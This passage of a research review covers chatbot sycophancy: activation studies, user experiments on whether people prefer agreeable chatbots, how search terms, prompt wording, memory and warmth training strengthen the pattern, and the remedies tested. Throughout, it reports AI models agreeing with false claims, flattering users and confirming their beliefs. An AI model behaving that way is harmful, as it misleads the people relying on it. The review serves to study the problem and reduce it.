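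Models seem to shift too far toward a user's belief, even when some shift is justified. Atwell and colleagues (2025), cited by Batista and Griffiths, found this by comparing models' shifts with those of an ideal reasoner.

### What internal studies add

Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to help show whether a model that agrees with a false claim has simply failed to recognise that it is false. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compared activations when models agreed with correct claims, agreed with incorrect ones, and praised the user. The two kinds of agreement looked alike in the early layers of processing but became almost entirely distinct in later ones. Praise was separate from both throughout.

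If the model's activations distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement, lack of knowledge does not fully explain sycophancy. Praise and agreement are also separate, so a developer could train a model to stop complimenting users without reducing how often it agrees with them. That would matter in political conversations, where Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts changed opinions but validation did not.

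To test whether such patterns affect behaviour, researchers add them to a model's activations or subtract them while it writes. When Yang and colleagues strengthened their agreement pattern, the average sycophancy of SmolLM3's replies to 20 prompts rose from 23.0 to 49.5 on a 100-point scale, but OLMo 3's barely changed. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a similar method sharply reduced agreement with false claims, while the model still agreed with well-established facts more than 70% of the time. It is unclear why the method was so selective, because the change it made overlapped about equally with the activations for deserved and undeserved agreement.

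The patterns also differ between models. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tried to predict from partly finished reasoning whether a model would end up agreeing with the user. A Llama model's activations predicted this much better than the words it had written so far, but for a Falcon model, the words predicted it better. These studies show that models can represent undeserved agreement separately, but not which stage of training taught a model to produce it.

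### Do companies profit from agreement?

Yang and colleagues point out that blaming preference training puts the responsibility on users' tastes, even though developers choose the training data and tend to gain from a chatbot that keeps people engaged. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to a flattering chatbot than to a critical one. But a company can profit from adding flattery only if people prefer the result to the chatbot they already have.

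Naveed and Fain tested this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was instructed to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful, another had no special instructions, and two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. Separately, 200 people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The last two columns show how much higher these people rated each of the other versions than the objective one, on five-point scales.

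| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People clearly liked the objective version least, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary version was already agreeable, matching the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time in tests where 50% would be neutral. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no demand for a chatbot more sycophantic than the default.

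The low ratings do not show that people wanted wrong answers. Participants did not see the accuracy test, and the questions they discussed had no correct answer. They may have disliked how the objective version disagreed, since its instructions changed its tone as well as its willingness to agree. Its users also finished less confident than they started in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version. Some people may find losing confidence unpleasant even when it benefits them.

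Ratings were also a poor guide to how well people wrote. In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. Their final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used, though people who used the objective version added the most words.

A company that relied on such ratings would therefore have a reason to keep its chatbot agreeable, but not to make it more so. Training could still make the chatbot more flattering than customers want, without the company choosing this. With about 50 people per version, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a preference as slight as 55 to 45, and the tuning formula shows how much such a preference could change the chatbot's behavior.

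There is little evidence about profit itself. None of these experiments measured what people paid for or whether they kept a subscription. Trial users liked the flattering GPT-4o update, but OpenAI soon withdrew it, so their approval was a poor guide even to what suited the company.

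## Which wordings and product features strengthen or weaken the pattern?

Training makes a chatbot more or less inclined to agree, but its answer also depends on how the user words the question, what came earlier in the conversation and what standing instructions the company has added. Researchers can change each of these last three while keeping the model the same, so they can tell what caused a difference more easily than when they compare two products.

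### Search terms that lean one way

A search engine can confirm people's beliefs without any data about them, because those beliefs affect what they type. Someone who suspects that caffeine is unhealthy may search for its risks and get a page of results about risks. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 people. They also found it in Google's records from the weeks after the 2020 American presidential election, when users in states with higher Republican vote shares searched more for "Trump won" relative to "Biden won".

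Most searches are not this one-sided. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine, crime rates and bitcoin, and wrote the search terms they would use to learn more. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. The direction of the terms correlated only weakly with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was higher (0.34) when 713 other people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of this second group said they had picked their search term to confirm what they already believed.

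Leung and Urminsky measured how search terms affect beliefs by randomly assigning 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, people's beliefs differed in the direction of the phrase they had used, by 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and as much as 1.39 for nuclear energy. The results pages caused this difference, rather than the phrases themselves. When 251 people saw the same page but believed it came from different searches, their beliefs did not differ.

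The search terms also affected what people chose. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those told to search for the health benefits of caffeine then picked a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those told to search for the risks.

ChatGPT's answers had a similar effect. In an experiment with 774 people, those who read GPT-3.5's replies to opposite phrases ended up with views about half a standard deviation apart on petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the replies acknowledged the other side.

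These effects are large partly because the researchers chose the phrases. In another experiment, 751 people researched caffeine on Google, some with their own search terms and the rest with "caffeine health benefits and risks". For every extra point in someone's initial rating of caffeine, their final rating was 0.64 points higher if they had used their own term and 0.55 points higher if they had used the broad one. So people largely kept their initial beliefs either way, and the direction of their search terms accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64. The experiment shows that people learned less from their own searches than from a broad one, but because everyone searched, it doesn't show that searching made them more biased.

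### From search box to conversation

People reveal more of their opinions when they write to a chatbot than when they type into a search box. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research universal health care, student debt or funding for sanctuary cities using either a search engine or one of two chatbots based on GPT-4. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents for each topic. The researchers subtracted the percentage of each person's queries that went against their existing view from the percentage that favoured it. The average difference was 1.5 points with the search engine and about 15 and 16 with the two chatbots. One chatbot user began a question with "College here in the USA is disgusting overpriced and greedy."

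However, their opinions hardly changed, and the essays they wrote afterwards leaned toward their initial view equally in all three groups. When shown two new articles, one on each side, chatbot users agreed more with the one that matched their view, by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points among search engine users.

Comparing only the queries exaggerates how much less biased web search is, because search engine users also choose which results to open. In this experiment, they opened an average of 4.5 articles that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it.

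In a second experiment, with 223 people, Sharma and colleagues slanted the chatbot toward or against the user's view. The first two columns of figures use the same kind of subtraction as before, and the last shows the change in opinion on a six-point scale.

| Chatbot's slant | Lean of queries (points) | Lean of essay (points) | Shift toward initial view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the user | 42.9 | 51.7 | +0.27 |
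| Neutral | 15.6 | 34.8 | 0.00 |
| Against the user | 12.3 | 15.6 | +0.08 |

People asked more one-sided questions when a chatbot agreed with them, and those questions would then bring more one-sided answers. They did not rate this chatbot as significantly more biased than a neutral one. A chatbot that opposed them affected what they wrote in their essays, but it did not lead them to ask more balanced questions than the neutral one did.

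The neutral group were chatbot users from the first experiment, so comparisons with them are less reliable than comparisons between the two slanted chatbots. The difference between the 0.27-point shift and the neutral group's shift was also only marginally significant (p = 0.053).

The more recent *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) found no difference between chat and search in how opinions changed. In the experiment, 194 people used either a web search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5-mini to research subjects such as school uniforms and vegetarianism. Opinions became stronger among 16.3% of the chatbot users and 17.7% of the search users, and weaker among 12.2% of the chatbot users and 11.5% of the search users. Afterwards, both groups could name about the same number of new arguments. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest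 difference. People may also have known the arguments about school uniforms too well for either tool to teach them much.

The two studies suggest that the chat format changes what people ask more than what they believe, at least when the answers are balanced. If they aren't, chatbot users may be less likely to find out. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues (2025) in which people using ChatGPT visited fewer outside websites than people using Google, though they did just as well at finding the best option. The paper also describes research in which people checked facts faster with a chatbot than with Wikipedia and were about as accurate.

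### Opinions in the prompt

Stating an opinion before asking a question seems to strengthen the pattern less than asking for support does. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts on topics ranging from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Every prompt stated a belief and ended with a yes-or-no question. Half also asked the model to focus on reasons that supported or challenged the belief. The researchers wrote opposite versions of each prompt, so a model that ignored the user would give the expected answer 50% of the time.

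When the user only stated a belief, the models agreed with it 47% to 57% of the time. When the user asked for supporting or opposing reasons, the models gave the answer that fitted the request from 59% of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 84% (Gemini 3 Pro). Giving models more time to reason made no systematic difference.

The requests even affected answers about facts. On whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, the models' answers fitted the request 75% of the time. If they were always right when the request pointed toward the truth, they must have been wrong half the time when it pointed away:

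(100% + 50%) / 2 = 75%

Some models justified their answers with the geometry of curved surfaces, where the angles add up to a different total. But this is not quite sycophancy, since a user who asks for reasons against their own view presumably wants to hear them. The models also had to answer yes or no, so they had little room to give the requested reasons and then explain why they were weak.

Chatbots tend to be more sycophantic when users state a view than when they ask a question. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared models' replies to statements and questions. According to Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*, the researchers tested 440 variations of prompts on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and rewording statements as questions reduced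 agreement bias by 24%. *Ask Don't Tell* also found that sycophancy rose steadily with the user's stated certainty and was higher when the user wrote in the first person.

Stating a belief may have had so little effect in Adas and colleagues' tests because all of their prompts contained a question. Suppose a tenant writes, "I'm sure my landlord has to repaint every year." The easiest reply is to accept the claim and suggest how to raise it with the landlord. If the tenant instead asks whether landlords have to repaint every year, the chatbot has to address the claim.

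A chatbot could automatically reword users' statements as questions before answering. Dubois and colleagues found that this reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's AI version of Bing did something similar when it changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons". However, it did not do this for every query, and people who used it to research caffeine still showed the narrow search effect.

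Rewording could also remove useful information. If a user says they are certain they have already taken today's tablets, their certainty is evidence that they have, and a reply that treats the matter as an open question could be confusing or even dangerous.

### Earlier messages, memory and warmth

An earlier message in a conversation can change a model's judgement, even if the message is neutral. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested eight models, most of them from 2024, on nine common errors of judgement, including the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. They presented each decision both neutrally and in a way designed to provoke the error, then scored how much the model's answer changed, from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the maximum). They did this with no earlier message, with a neutral one and with one in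 which the user showed a bias. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

Six of the eight models were more biased after a biased message than with no message. But a neutral message raised the bias scores of seven models, and for most of them it raised the score more than a biased message did. The increase after a biased message therefore doesn't show that the models picked up the user's bias. The models were also no more likely to show the user's particular bias than a different one.

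The reason for the increase is unclear. The score measures the size of a bias but not its direction, so messages that merely made a model's answers more erratic could also have raised the score.

These tests used a single earlier message, whereas real conversations can contain hundreds. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites research finding that interaction context often increases sycophancy. A chatbot with a memory can carry some of that context from one conversation to the next, and OpenAI listed memory among the changes that may together have made GPT-4o so flattering in April 2025. The three-week experiment on personal advice cannot show how memory affects users, because its software erased the history after every conversation.

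Training language models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to research cited in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone made no significant difference in imagined disputes, but the two findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues changed only the style of the reply, whereas warmth training can change what the model says. A model trained to be friendly may therefore correct people less often, even though a friendly tone may do little harm by itself.

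Many products let users choose a chatbot's personality, which could have similar effects. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how a chatbot's persona affects people. In one study (Nißen and colleagues, 2022), some groups of users liked a healthcare chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again, when it behaved like a peer instead of an expert. Someone who chooses a friendlier persona might also get more agreement without asking for it. A blunt persona may not help for long, since Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that models drift noticeably from an assigned persona within about eight turns.

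### Telling the chatbot not to flatter

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction to the model. Keough tested two in his audit of Gemini. One was a five-sentence instruction to put truth above agreement and challenge false premises. The other was a procedure that required the model to work out whether the user was playing a role, check the claims and state whether it would agree before answering.

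On Keough's scale, where 1 is the lowest possible score, average sycophancy fell from 2.21 without instructions to 1.42 with the procedure and 1.16 with the direct instruction. The direct instruction brought the average almost nine-tenths of the way down to the minimum. It did better than the procedure in all eight versions of Gemini except 3.0 Flash.

Keough suspects that the longer procedure left room for replies that refuse a request but still flatter the user. One user wanted to claim 90% of their house as a home office for tax purposes. Gemini told them it could "absolutely validate the spirit of your protest", but the judge counted the reply as a refusal. Keough did not test whether the procedure causes such replies.

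The direct instruction had its largest effect on demands for praise, where the average score fell from 3.27 to 1.28. This drop may matter less for people's beliefs than its size suggests, because one-sided facts, not validation, hardened opinions in Rathje and colleagues' political experiments. Keough scored only Gemini's replies, so his audit cannot show whether the instruction would have changed anyone's beliefs.

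It also doesn't show whether the instruction caused needless disagreement. Because all of Keough's prompts invited flattery, a model that objected to everything would have scored very well. A fair test would include as many users who were right.

The risk is greater when an instruction targets the user instead of the claim. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) tested an instruction that began "Be skeptical of information that comes directly from the user", placing it before each of the user's later messages. Repeating an instruction could help if models drift away from it, but this one applies equally to correct users. For example, a woman who reports that a mole has changed shape may be the only source of information about it.

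Users may also dislike a less flattering chatbot, as they disliked Naveed and Fain's objective version of GPT-5.4-mini. An instruction that limited flattery without making the chatbot cold might avoid this.

### Remedies tested on people

Leung and Urminsky tried several ways of reducing the narrow search effect and measured what people believed afterwards. Asking people to do a second search about caffeine did not help. If anything, their final beliefs correlated more strongly with their initial ones than after a single search (0.73 compared with 0.58), though the difference could be due to chance.

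Asking people to imagine the opposite search worked better. In an experiment with 431 people, those who searched for caffeine's benefits rated it 1.67 points healthier than those who searched for its risks. The difference fell by about half, to 0.87 points, when people first considered how their beliefs might have changed if they had used the other term. They did this only because the researchers reminded them to.

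Leung and Urminsky then changed the answers instead. They had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Some people got the most relevant answer, and others got a balanced one with several perspectives. Both answers were about 250 words long. People who got the balanced answer had a more positive view of this effect, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and rated their answer as equally useful and relevant. Broader search results also changed beliefs without lowering these ratings.

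This is better evidence than an audit of replies, because it shows that a small change in instructions can affect what people think. But it shows only a change in the average belief. Leung and Urminsky did not test whether the balanced chatbot brought people with opposite views closer together, and becoming more optimistic about ageing does not necessarily make people's beliefs more accurate. The best evidence that broader information makes people less attached to their initial beliefs is the Google experiment on caffeine, which found a modest effect.

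These remedies may also work less well when people are strongly committed to their beliefs. Leung and Urminsky expect broader answers to help most when beliefs are easy to change, and they kept their experiment on ageing separate from the debate over President Biden's age. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment on political topics, a chatbot slanted against the user's views made essays more balanced but did not significantly change opinions compared with a neutral one.

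Broader search results can do harm when one side of a question is false. Leung and Urminsky give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace. Broader results could show accurate information to someone who searched for the conspiracy theory, but they could also introduce other people to the theory.

In a survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in a "Search Broadly" button. That does not show how many would use it, and the people most convinced they are right might see the least reason to.

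Ghosh and colleagues suggest showing several viewpoints at once. In their design, a user's question would get separate answers from a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher, and the user would have to weigh them. They have not tested this design, but they review evidence from related ones. In one study of 94 university students, those using a chatbot that asked probing questions scored higher on their research projects and on a measure of reflective thinking.

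Several AI agents can also put more pressure on people than one can. Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment by Song and colleagues (2025) in which a group of AI agents shifted opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did, especially among younger and less educated people. If most of the agents agree with the user, they could reinforce the user's view more than one chatbot would.

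Personas with different names usually run on the same model, so they may share its mistakes and omissions. In the deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues used for comparison, by contrast, the objections came from people with different experiences. An invented sceptic might supply some of the same objections, but it might also create unwarranted doubt about a settled question.
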